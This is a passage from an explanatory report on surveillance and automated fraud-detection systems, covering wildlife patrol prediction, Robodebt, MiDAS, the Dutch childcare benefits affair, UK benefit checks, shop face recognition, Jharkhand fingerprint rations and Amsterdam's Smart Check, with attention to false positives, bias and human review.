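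Bashir Hangi, a spokesperson for the Uganda Wildlife Authority, denied that its rangers or the army enter communities. "Spying on them is not our work," he said, adding that people who want ivory come with guns and the authority has to be ready for them. Annet Tuheisomwe, the authority's head of prosecutions, said that it keeps information confidential when devices happen to record something outside the park, and that only people who commit crimes should worry. But Oyaka says he was arrested without having committed a crime.

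The claims from Kruger are older. ZAM draws on research that Mbuelo Laura Mashau published in 2022 about events up to a decade earlier in Huntingdon, a village near the park. Residents said helicopters flew low enough to shake their roofs, and security forces then kicked down doors and tortured suspects for information about poaching. A spokesperson for the park said South African National Parks, which runs it, "is not aware of these allegations". ZAM says the situation has reportedly improved, but people still notice the surveillance. A land-rights activist who drives past the park's cameras wondered whether going to a community meeting would get her number plate flagged.

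The arrests and raids that villagers describe would not have required EarthRanger. ZAM also warns that officials could combine EcoScope with phone, vehicle and camera data to profile groups and pick "hot spots" for heavier policing. This concern is reasonable, but it is not evidence that Ugandan officials have used the software that way.

### Predicting where to patrol

Some software is designed to find such hot spots before anyone commits an offence there. The computer scientist Milind Tambe and his colleagues developed the best-known example, PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security). It divides a reserve into small squares and uses records of where rangers have patrolled and where they found snares or other signs of poaching. A model learns how these finds relate to features such as terrain and distance from a road. It then estimates the risk in each square, and the software suggests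 patrol routes.

Rangers find snares only where they look. Suppose two squares contain equally many snares, and a patrol finds one a day in either square. If rangers spend ten days in the first square and one day in the second, they will record ten snares in the first and one in the second. Software that used only these totals would send them back to the first square, where they would find still more. Dividing by the number of patrol days corrects the mistake, and PAWS's designers have built models that account for patrol effort. But even a good correction has little data to use for places that rangers rarely visit.

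An accurate prediction can still be hard on people who live nearby, because it concerns a place rather than a person. Suppose snares are five times as common in one square, and rangers patrol it five times as often and question everyone they meet. A woman who crosses that square to gather firewood will be questioned about five times as often as a woman in the next valley, though she is no more likely to be a poacher. And if the patrol records list firewood gathering as an offence, the software will learn to send rangers wherever women gather wood.

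Such tools may also direct attention towards small offenders and away from larger causes of damage. In *Automating violence?* (2022), Parris-Piper, Dressler and colleagues make this argument about Palawan, an island in the Philippines where conservation groups and technology companies have promoted smart cameras and sound sensors. They warn that the equipment could intensify surveillance of Indigenous people while oil palm plantations and nickel mines spread into the same forests. They present Palawan as an illustration of the risk, not as proof that the technology has caused it. Patrol prediction clearly carries the same risk, since a model trained on snares would not predict mines.

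## Official inquiries: benefit fraud checks and shop face recognition

Simlai's interviews at Corbett couldn't show how many people the surveillance had kept out. Courts, auditors and commissions can often get such numbers, because they can order an organisation to hand over its emails, legal advice and case files. In the past decade they have examined several systems that agencies and shops set up to protect money or goods, but that stopped thousands of honest people.

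### Robodebt: debts calculated from an average

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a scheme that became known as Robodebt to try to recover welfare overpayments from people who had under-reported their earnings. Centrelink, the welfare agency, based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually gave only a total for the year. The scheme's software divided that total evenly across the fortnights, as if the person had earned the same amount in each one. It used no machine learning and made no predictions.

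A simplified example shows what went wrong. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman has no work for half the year and correctly receives A$500 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$6,500. She then finds a job, leaves the benefit and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that income would have been due

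500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50 a fortnight,

or A$650 over the 13 fortnights. The software therefore calculates a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for people whose pay never changes but fails for people who move in and out of work, the group most likely to need unemployment benefit.

Under Australian law, Centrelink had to prove that a debt existed. In practice, it wrote to people about the discrepancy and left them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, Centrelink used the average and sometimes added a 10 percent fee.

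Robodebt collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful. The judge who approved a later class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging alone probably had no legal basis.

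The Commission also reported that the government had expected to save about A$4.7 billion but lost about A$565 million after refunds and running costs. The government had already agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### MiDAS: fraud findings without an official

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused people of fraud. In 2013 it introduced a system called MiDAS, which compared the earnings claimants reported with those employers reported. MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so someone who had lost a job halfway through could appear to have hidden several weeks' pay. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud.

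*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a study of fraud detection in American welfare, reports that MiDAS accused more than 40,000 people of fraud over two years with no human involvement. The state demanded its money back plus a 400 percent penalty, so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy. Gilman adds that the system didn't separate fraud from innocent mistakes, and that its notices led people to admit fraud by accident. Better wage data would have corrected the sums, but fraud depends on intent, which wage data don't record.

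Gilman cites an audit that found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. That figure comes from the state's first review, which covered about 22,000 cases. In the full review, which Robert Charette reported on in IEEE Spectrum in 2018, 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of 22,589 findings in which an employee had taken some part. The error rate was therefore still very high when a person was involved. Staff may also have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure exactly how much they helped.

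Michigan ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants sued. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed the accused to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch politicians demanded tougher checks in 2013, after reporters revealed that gangs had been bringing Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits. The Tax Administration, which pays parents' childcare benefit in advance, began using a model trained on past applications to score new ones by how likely they were to be wrong. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the system showed staff no reasons for a high score.

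One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the Tax Administration had kept records it no longer needed of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. In 2021 the authority fined the Tax Administration €2.75 million.

Families could also become suspects without being selected by the model. Fraud investigators looked for dishonest childcare agencies, and when they suspected one, they could stop payments to all its customers. In 2014, about 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven lost their benefit this way. This was a clear case of class exclusion, because investigators treated a family's choice of childminder as a proxy for fraud.

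The repayment rule did the worst damage. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The state pays €10,000 and the parents must pay €2,000, but they can prove they paid only €1,500. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by about €400, but in such cases the Tax Administration demanded all €10,000 back. If it decided the parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it could also refuse them an affordable payment plan.

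A more accurate model wouldn't have protected these parents, and might have found more of them, because they had broken the rule as officials read it. The use of nationality still mattered because it helped determine which families officials applied the rule to.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, found that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the Tax Administration and ministers. Parliament had passed a law that made no allowance for hardship, and the highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing reading of it until October 2019. The national ombudsman, two journalists, a few persistent MPs and a lawyer for the Eindhoven families exposed the affair. The government resigned in January 2021, and by 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 parents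 as victims.

### Flight records and British child benefit

A newer British case began with a successful pilot. Child Benefit goes mainly to people who live in the UK, but some families move abroad without telling the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office which claimants had flown out and apparently not returned for at least 12 weeks. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by the UK's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, explains that the data recorded who intended to fly, so a family that cancelled a holiday could seem to have emigrated. The data also left out ferries and trains, so a family that flew to France and came home by train still seemed to be in France.

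HMRC knew the data were unreliable. In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a person was still working in the UK and removed 12 percent of the matches. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries and judged 61 percent of the claims ineligible.

Before the full launch in August 2025, the experienced staff were unavailable. HMRC used temporary staff, decided that the payroll check was too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The flight data also covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. Travellers to most European countries now received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The pilot's results therefore came from a process that HMRC no longer used. As in the pilot, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, before the family could reply.

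HMRC suspended child benefit payments to 23,794 families. It stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October, after a surge in calls from claimants, questions from MPs and a series of articles in the Guardian and The Detail. One of those articles, *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation*, describes how unused travel bookings made families look as if they had emigrated. By late July 2026, HMRC had found about 14,400 of the families eligible and 9,300 ineligible, according to a letter to MPs from its chief executive, Marks (2026). In Northern Ireland, where people often fly from Belfast and come home through Dublin, 744 of the 826 affected families were eligible.

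The 9,300 claims that HMRC counted as ineligible may still include some eligible families, because HMRC ended payments to people who didn't answer its letter. The count was about 1,000 in December, rose to 9,600 by February, and fell to 9,300 as some families successfully challenged the decision. The published totals don't separate families whom HMRC showed to be abroad from those who never replied. Someone who has moved to Spain may ignore the letter, but so may a parent who can't cope with 70 questions. Counting both as ineligible makes the system look more precise.

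HMRC pointed out that complaints had stayed low, and by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. But it had taken more than 22,500 calls about the checks, so the number of complaints was a poor guide to the scale of the problem, as it was at Corbett.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. It now looks at payroll records first, leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland, and gives people a month to reply before it suspends payments. Almost half of the first 650 or so cases it closed involved ineligible claims, so the checks still found incorrect claims with these safeguards in place.

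### The model that checks Universal Credit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance, a loan to live on until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. In an 18-month period before 2020, it received about 100,000 fraudulent requests for advances, worth £100 million to £150 million, according to *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs from the department's top official.

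Since May 2022, DWP has used a machine learning model trained on past claims to score each request for fraud risk. If the score is above a threshold, DWP holds the payment until a caseworker reviews the request and decides whether to pay.

DWP did not publish its early tests of the model for bias. A campaign group, the Public Law Project, obtained an internal analysis under freedom of information law, and Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that it showed significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. In July 2025, DWP published a newer analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It compares how often the model referred people in each group with how often caseworkers then refused the money. In the table, 1 means the same as the comparison group, which is people aged 35 to 44 for age and UK nationals for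 nationality.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral led to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The model overestimated the risk from older people, since it referred them more often and those referrals were correct less often. The extreme figure for those aged 66 and over comes from an unusual group that made up only 0.1 percent of the data.

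The figures for non-UK nationals are harder to interpret. If fraudulent requests were about twice as common in that group, a well-calibrated model would produce this pattern. DWP adds that fraudsters lie about who they are, so a high rate of fraud in a group's requests doesn't mean its members commit more fraud. Either way, an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely as an honest UK national to have a request delayed.

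The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. After seeing confidential material, it was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model" (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). If so, other information in the claims must produce the difference. Similarly, removing nationality from the Dutch model might not have been enough to make it treat foreigners equally.

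DWP couldn't test for bias by race or disability because too few of the people it referred had answered its equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

The model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as random selection, but DWP's analysis does not give the overall share of the model's referrals that were fraudulent. DWP puts fraud and error in advances at between zero and £60 million a year, or at most 7.5 percent of the money paid. As a rough upper estimate, if 7.5 percent of requests were fraudulent, about 22 percent of the model's referrals would be fraudulent and nearly four in five would be legitimate. This estimate treats shares of money as shares of requests, and DWP's figure leaves out some fraud that it had already stopped.

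DWP also counts a referral as correct whenever a caseworker refuses the money. If the model referred an honest applicant who was then refused because they couldn't produce the right document, that referral would count as correct.

Most mistakes do fairly little harm. When caseworkers approved a referred request, the median delay was one day. A day's delay would matter to people with no money for food, and they may also have to find more evidence. But they can apply again if DWP refuses, and a refusal doesn't end their main claim.

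The model's savings have also been small. Schofield told MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals, and that DWP's other controls had prevented much more fraud. The department doesn't know what the model cost, because it can't separate that from its other spending on data analysis. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates that the refusals amounted to less than 0.2 percent of advances a year. He also reports that DWP withheld 17 fields from the model's official transparency record, saying the details could help fraudsters. DWP sent MPs a further assessment of the model's effectiveness in July 2026, which they published in September.

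### Face recognition in shops

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to keep out thieves. It built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people whom staff had linked to theft or other trouble, often using blurred pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. When a customer's face resembled one on the watchlist, staff received an alert on their phones and could be told to follow the customer, tell the person to leave or call the police.

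The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, brought a case against the company in December 2023. It said in its complaint that the system had produced thousands of false matches, and that staff had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. In five days, a single picture on the watchlist set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles, more shops than one person could have visited in that time.

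False matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones. The Commission said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked how often it was wrong, so the company had little chance of noticing the disparity.

Rite Aid had already switched the system off when Reuters published an investigation in July 2020. In 2023 it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security, but disputed the allegations and described the system as a limited pilot. Because the company settled, no court tested the evidence.

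A watchlist also depends on both matching faces correctly and listing the right people, and accuracy figures for face recognition measure only the matching. The software may correctly match a customer to their picture on the list even though they never stole anything.

In June 2025, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner reported on a more careful system. The supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island had tried face recognition in 25 shops for six months in 2024. The cameras scanned faces about 226 million times and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 as matches. Judged by those staff checks, the software raised a false alert only about once in every 420,000 scans. Nearly a third of its alerts were still false, because so few customers were on the watchlist.

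In the face recognition trial, two trained employees had to agree on a match before anyone acted, and the shops deleted nearly all other face images within a minute. An evaluation estimated that the trial reduced serious harmful behaviour by 16 percent, and the commissioner found that it complied with privacy law. But the two-person check failed at least once, when staff in Rotorua wrongly told a Māori woman that the shop had banned her.

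Australian authorities have disagreed about how far theft justifies scanning shoppers' faces. In September 2025 the Privacy Commissioner ruled that the department store chain Kmart had broken the law by scanning everyone who entered 28 of its shops in order to catch refund fraud. She thought the system had done little to prevent fraud and that Kmart had less intrusive options. In February 2026 a tribunal accepted the use of face scanning by Bunnings, a hardware chain whose staff had faced violence, but found that Bunnings hadn't properly told customers about it. Both rulings mainly concerned the privacy of everyone scanned, so they don't show how many innocent people the shops turned away.

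### Bad predictions and harsh rules

The table separates the systems that misjudged people from those whose rules would have been harsh even if the judgement had been right.

| System | What it got wrong about people | What the organisation did to them | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Treated average income as actual income | Made them disprove the debt | A court case |
| MiDAS | Averaged wages and took silence for fraud | Added a 400 percent penalty | Lawsuits |
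| Dutch childcare benefits | Treated nationality and choice of agency as signs of fraud | Reclaimed the whole benefit over small gaps | Journalists, MPs and a change in court rulings |
| Child Benefit checks | Took missing return flights for emigration | Suspended payments before they could reply | Calls, press reports and MPs; restarted with changes |
| Universal Credit advances | Overestimated the risk from older people | Held the payment, typically for a day | Still in use |
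| Rite Aid | Matched faces to poor pictures | Followed, searched or ejected them | The company, by July 2020 |

A system's precision is a poor guide to how much harm it does. About 39 percent of the families in HMRC's checks turned out to be ineligible, probably a better rate than the advances model achieves. But HMRC left thousands of eligible families without a payment for weeks, whereas the advances model usually delays people by a day. Even with the same faulty flight data, HMRC could have done far less damage by writing to families before stopping their payments, as it now does.

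Robodebt needed fortnightly pay records, which would have removed the false debts, and a requirement for Centrelink to prove each debt, which would have forced it to find those records. Anyone could check the fixed calculation by hand, so the secrecy of machine learning can't explain why the scheme lasted four years. Officials continued it despite legal advice against it, much as WWF kept supporting guards after receiving reports of abuse.

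Inquiries are biased evidence because governments set them up after something has gone badly wrong. They show how a system can fail but not how often such systems do. Denmark has about 100 machine learning models for tackling fraud, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), and cases like Robodebt can't show how many of them work well. The lack of a scandal doesn't prove that a model is harmless either, since HMRC's flight data got little attention until families started phoning. The New Zealand inquiry and DWP's figures are better evidence about ordinary use, though DWP runs the model its figures describe.

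### What the agencies say in their defence

DWP overpaid an estimated £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3 percent of its spending on benefits, through fraud and error. In the United States, thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11 to 15 percent of the total paid out. Gilman, a strong critic of automated checks, accepts that this fraud was real and that governments have to fight it, but she attributes most of it to organised criminals using stolen identities. Checking whether claimants declared all their wages won't detect that kind of fraud.

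A large total also doesn't justify every tool. The advances model saved £4.4 million over three years, which is tiny compared with £9.5 billion a year. The case for HMRC's checks is stronger, with estimated savings of £60 million from the first launch. HMRC had predicted a return of £14 for every £1 spent, but that calculation counted only what the government spent. It left out the weeks that eligible families went without money, which amounts to setting C_FP, the cost of a wrongful block, at zero.

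DWP and HMRC both argue that without a way to pick out risky claims, they would have to demand evidence from everybody, which would be worse. This is a reasonable argument if the targeting works. DWP also runs a large programme that uses simple rules to pick existing Universal Credit claims for review. In 2024–25, only 20 percent of the claims it reviewed were incorrect, although a random sample had found errors in 24 percent. DWP told the National Audit Office that the figures aren't fully comparable, because the random sample counts errors as small as 10 pence. Four in five of the people reviewed had correct claims but still had to send evidence within two weeks or risk losing their payments. DWP is now testing an AI model to choose claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

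### Human review in name only

The agencies' most common assurance is that a person makes the final decision. In October 2026, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation. DWP replied that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This reply is consistent with a model that sends requests to caseworkers, but it included none of the figures the MP had asked for.

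HMRC likewise told auditors that it had used no automated decision-making and that staff had suspended each payment by hand. Their involvement didn't protect the 14,400 eligible families. Temporary staff checked the same flight records as the software, without the payroll check that could have contradicted them. Dutch officials were in a similar position, since they saw that an application was suspicious but not why. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a review of such safeguards, Ben Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable.

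Review works better when the reviewer has separate evidence and acts before anyone is harmed. Staff in New Zealand's supermarkets could compare the customer with the picture, and they rejected 534 of the software's alerts. DWP mixes the model's referrals with randomly chosen requests and hides the scores, so caseworkers can't simply defer to the software. The random requests also reveal fraud that the model missed, but to find honest people whom caseworkers refused, DWP would have to investigate a sample of its refusals.

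## Trials: stricter eligibility checks put to the test

The inquiries into systems such as Robodebt could establish what went wrong, but not how much money governments would have wrongly paid out without the checks. A trial can estimate this if its organisers introduce the check in some places and not others, or at least compare it with the method it replaces. Researchers and officials have tried this, some much more carefully than others, for food rations in India, welfare applications in Amsterdam and housing benefit in Britain.

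### Fingerprints for rice in Jharkhand

India's Public Distribution System sells grain to poor households at a token price through licensed shops. In Jharkhand, in eastern India, most eligible households could buy 5 kilograms per person each month. Dealers diverted some of the grain by recording sales that had not happened and selling it elsewhere, a loss economists call leakage. To reduce it, the state gave shops machines that compare a customer's fingerprint with the record held under her Aadhaar, or national identity, number.

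Such a check can make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful inclusion gives grain to someone with no right to it, or to a dealer collecting the share of a family that exists only on paper. Wrongful exclusion, the false positive here, denies grain to a household that has a right to it. Either mistake may involve the same 25 kilograms, but the state bears the loss in the first case, while in the second a family of five loses a month's subsidised food.

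Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, measured both mistakes. The state could not install all the machines at once, so a lottery decided which sub-districts got them first. Of 132 sub-districts with about 15 million beneficiaries, 87 received the machines early and 45 waited. The researchers asked households what they had received and compared the answers with what the government had sent to the shops. Because the lottery made the two groups alike on average, the researchers could attribute any large difference between them to the machines.

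The fingerprint check did not measurably reduce leakage. The average household received about as much grain as before, but its cost of collecting the grain, including wasted trips, rose by about 17 percent, or 7 rupees a month. The households hurt most were the nearly one in four that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card when the trial began. The value of what they received fell by about 10 percent, a loss mostly hidden in the overall average, as at the invented gate.

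A likely reason for the lack of benefit is that a fingerprint proves a customer came to the shop, but not how much rice she received. A dealer can take her fingerprint, record 25 kilograms and hand over 22, and she may have nowhere else to get rice.

### When the state began to use the records

The machines also recorded every sale, and in mid-2017 the state used those records to calculate how much unsold grain each shop should still have. It subtracted that amount from the next deliveries. Many dealers no longer had the grain, so their shops ran short, and they passed part of the shortage on to customers.

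Leakage now fell a great deal, but households bore roughly a fifth to a third of the cut in deliveries. The state stopped two to four kilograms from leaking for every kilogram that households lost. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much more a kilogram is worth to a poor family than to the treasury, which is another form of the ratio of C_FP to C_FN. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point during the reforms.

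The evidence for this second stage is somewhat weaker. The state cut deliveries in both sets of sub-districts, so the researchers had to rely on the sudden change over time rather than the lottery. The state also dropped the policy after a few months.

The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors thought the researchers had summarised their own findings misleadingly. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze argued that the short episode did not alter a diagnosis of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues defended their reading. The two sides disagree less about the numbers than about what counts as the reform. If the reform means asking for a fingerprint, Drèze is right, and the randomised evidence supports him. But the state could not have cut deliveries in this way without the machines' records, so the temporary gain was partly due to the machines.

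Muralidharan and colleagues trace much of the harm to the way the state managed the change. It could, for instance, have written off the missing stock and started afresh. Their earlier experiment in Andhra Pradesh, where the state introduced biometric cards for wages and pensions, supports this view. Leakage fell without any sign that eligible people lost access, and people without a card could still get paid. Their review of both studies makes five recommendations, the first of which is to build in safeguards.

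### How Amsterdam defined a fair check

After the Dutch childcare benefits affair, Amsterdam tried to build a fraud check that would not discriminate. A caseworker reviews every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or turn up at the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city hoped a model called Smart Check would be better at choosing which applications to investigate, so that investigators could check fewer people and find more errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

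Three newsrooms, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, obtained the model and its results. Their account, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), describes a careful project. The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and it used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which might reveal ethnicity. They also chose a type of model whose workings people can follow.

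They also had to define "fair". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows how much their definition mattered for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
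| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The third row shows the false positive rate. The model was 70 percent more likely to flag a blameless foreigner than a blameless Dutch citizen. In the last row, the Dutch fare worse, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. When groups differ in the share of members who need investigating, an imperfect model generally can't treat them equally on all these measures.

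The city wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so it chose the second row, the share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. That aim is sensible, but the measure doesn't account for how many people in each group had nothing to investigate. The figures imply that this was about 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 53 percent of Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged the same share of each group, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would therefore still be about 30 percent more likely to be flagged than a blameless Dutch applicant. The labels also come from investigators, who may have been harder on some groups.

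### Correcting the model in the lab

In 2022 the city ran the first model on about eleven months of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

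The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction, towards wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those of non-Western applicants and more to those of Western applicants. Among cases that had not deserved it, they did the reverse. The retrained model associated a foreign background less strongly with a faulty application, and the gap by nationality almost disappeared. In internal tests it was also 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

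But the correction shifted some of the errors to other people. The city hadn't looked at parenthood, and the model, which had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, became even more so after the reweighting. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) finds in simulations that the technique most harms small groups in which the predicted outcome is more common. Neither overall accuracy nor the usual measures of equality between groups reveal this harm, so the paper recommends comparing each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

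Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned in writing that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The live pilot

For about three months in 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and the people it flagged could be investigated. It flagged more applicants than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying those who needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than foreigners. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

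The model flagged too many applicants because of the mix of cases in its training data. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of applicants in practice. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. If 7 percent of real applicants needed investigating, Elkan's correction for base rates converts a score of 0.56 to a probability of about 9 percent that an applicant needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

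A higher threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction. Part of the change may have been due to chance, since the pilot was small. If the model wrongly flagged 200 people from equal numbers of male and female applicants, a gap of 22 percent would mean about 110 women and 90 men, and chance alone could easily produce that split. A pilot this small could hardly have shown that the model was fair, either.

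The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it looks. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced their first screening during the pilot, so the city could compare it only with their earlier record, not with what they would have done with the same applications. Privacy law kept the newsrooms from seeing individual cases, so they sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

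Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. His team wanted about another year to improve it, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the council that he would have found enormous bias very hard to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him for it.

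The city's public register of algorithms now lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry, Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It still describes the model as better than staff at choosing whom to investigate and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. Both claims date from before the pilot, which did not support either of them.

### A model that did half as well as its pilot

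Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had a better pilot but a worse follow-up. Housing benefit helps tenants on low incomes with their rent, and local councils pay it. DWP built a model, without machine learning, that ranks claims by risk using details such as the claimant's age, sex, number of children and type of tenancy. According to DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020), the model predicts whether a claimant's circumstances have changed. It does not predict fraud, and a claimant whose rent or working hours have changed may not have told the council yet.

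In 2019, 16 councils tested the model by fully reviewing claims it ranked as high or medium risk. They found that 64 percent of the high-risk claims were wrong. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) says that DWP used this result to justify introducing the model for all housing benefit claimants.

The campaign group then used freedom of information law to obtain figures from the algorithm's live use. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reported that only 37 percent of the flagged claims were wrong in 2020–21, 34 percent in 2021–22 and 37 percent in 2022–23. About two-thirds were legitimate, and councils had needlessly investigated more than 200,000 people.

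DWP has not explained the fall, but a model's precision can drop between a pilot and full use for several reasons, even if nobody changes the model.

One reason precision can fall is that officials go further down the ranking. DWP told councils in a circular to review the 200,000 riskiest claims in the country, and Runnymede Borough Council's *Housing benefit accuracy* mentions a list of 400,000. Suppose 64 percent of the riskiest 50,000 claims were wrong, as in the pilot, and 28 percent of the next 150,000 were wrong. Reviewing all 200,000 would give a precision of 37 percent.

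The base rate, the share of claims that are incorrect, may also fall. If it fell from 25 to 10 percent, the model's precision would drop from 64 to 37 percent, even if the model could still tell correct claims from incorrect ones just as well. Live use began in October 2020, when the pandemic had changed many people's work and claimants of working age were gradually moving to Universal Credit.

Results can also depend on who carries out the reviews. The 16 councils in the pilot may have been unusually thorough or had worse records to begin with. HMRC's child benefit checks did much worse after temporary staff took over from experienced ones. Departments also tend to launch the systems whose pilots went well, and some of those pilots will have gone well by luck.

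Precision fell at launch and then stayed about the same. If the reviews had slowly used up the supply of incorrect claims, precision should have declined year by year. A longer list, a different way of working or the pandemic fits this pattern better.

The scheme still paid for itself, saving £2.71 for each pound spent on full reviews in 2021–22. The fruitless checks cost about £4.4 million, or roughly £20 each, so DWP could be wrong most of the time and still save money. Its larger programme of Universal Credit reviews also found fewer incorrect claims than expected, yet the National Audit Office puts the savings over three years at £581 million, 11 percent above the forecast. A department that tracks only savings has no reason to notice how many of the claims it reviews are correct.

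The savings do not account for the burden a review places on the claimant. The Guardian cites an inquiry by the Information Commissioner into 11 councils' use of algorithms in welfare and social care, which found no evidence of harm or financial loss to claimants. A review is milder than a Robodebt demand, but the model is the least well tested of the three systems. DWP's published account of the pilot mentions no random sample of claims, so the 64 percent figure can't show how much better the model was than choosing claims at random.

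### Whether Amsterdam's test failed

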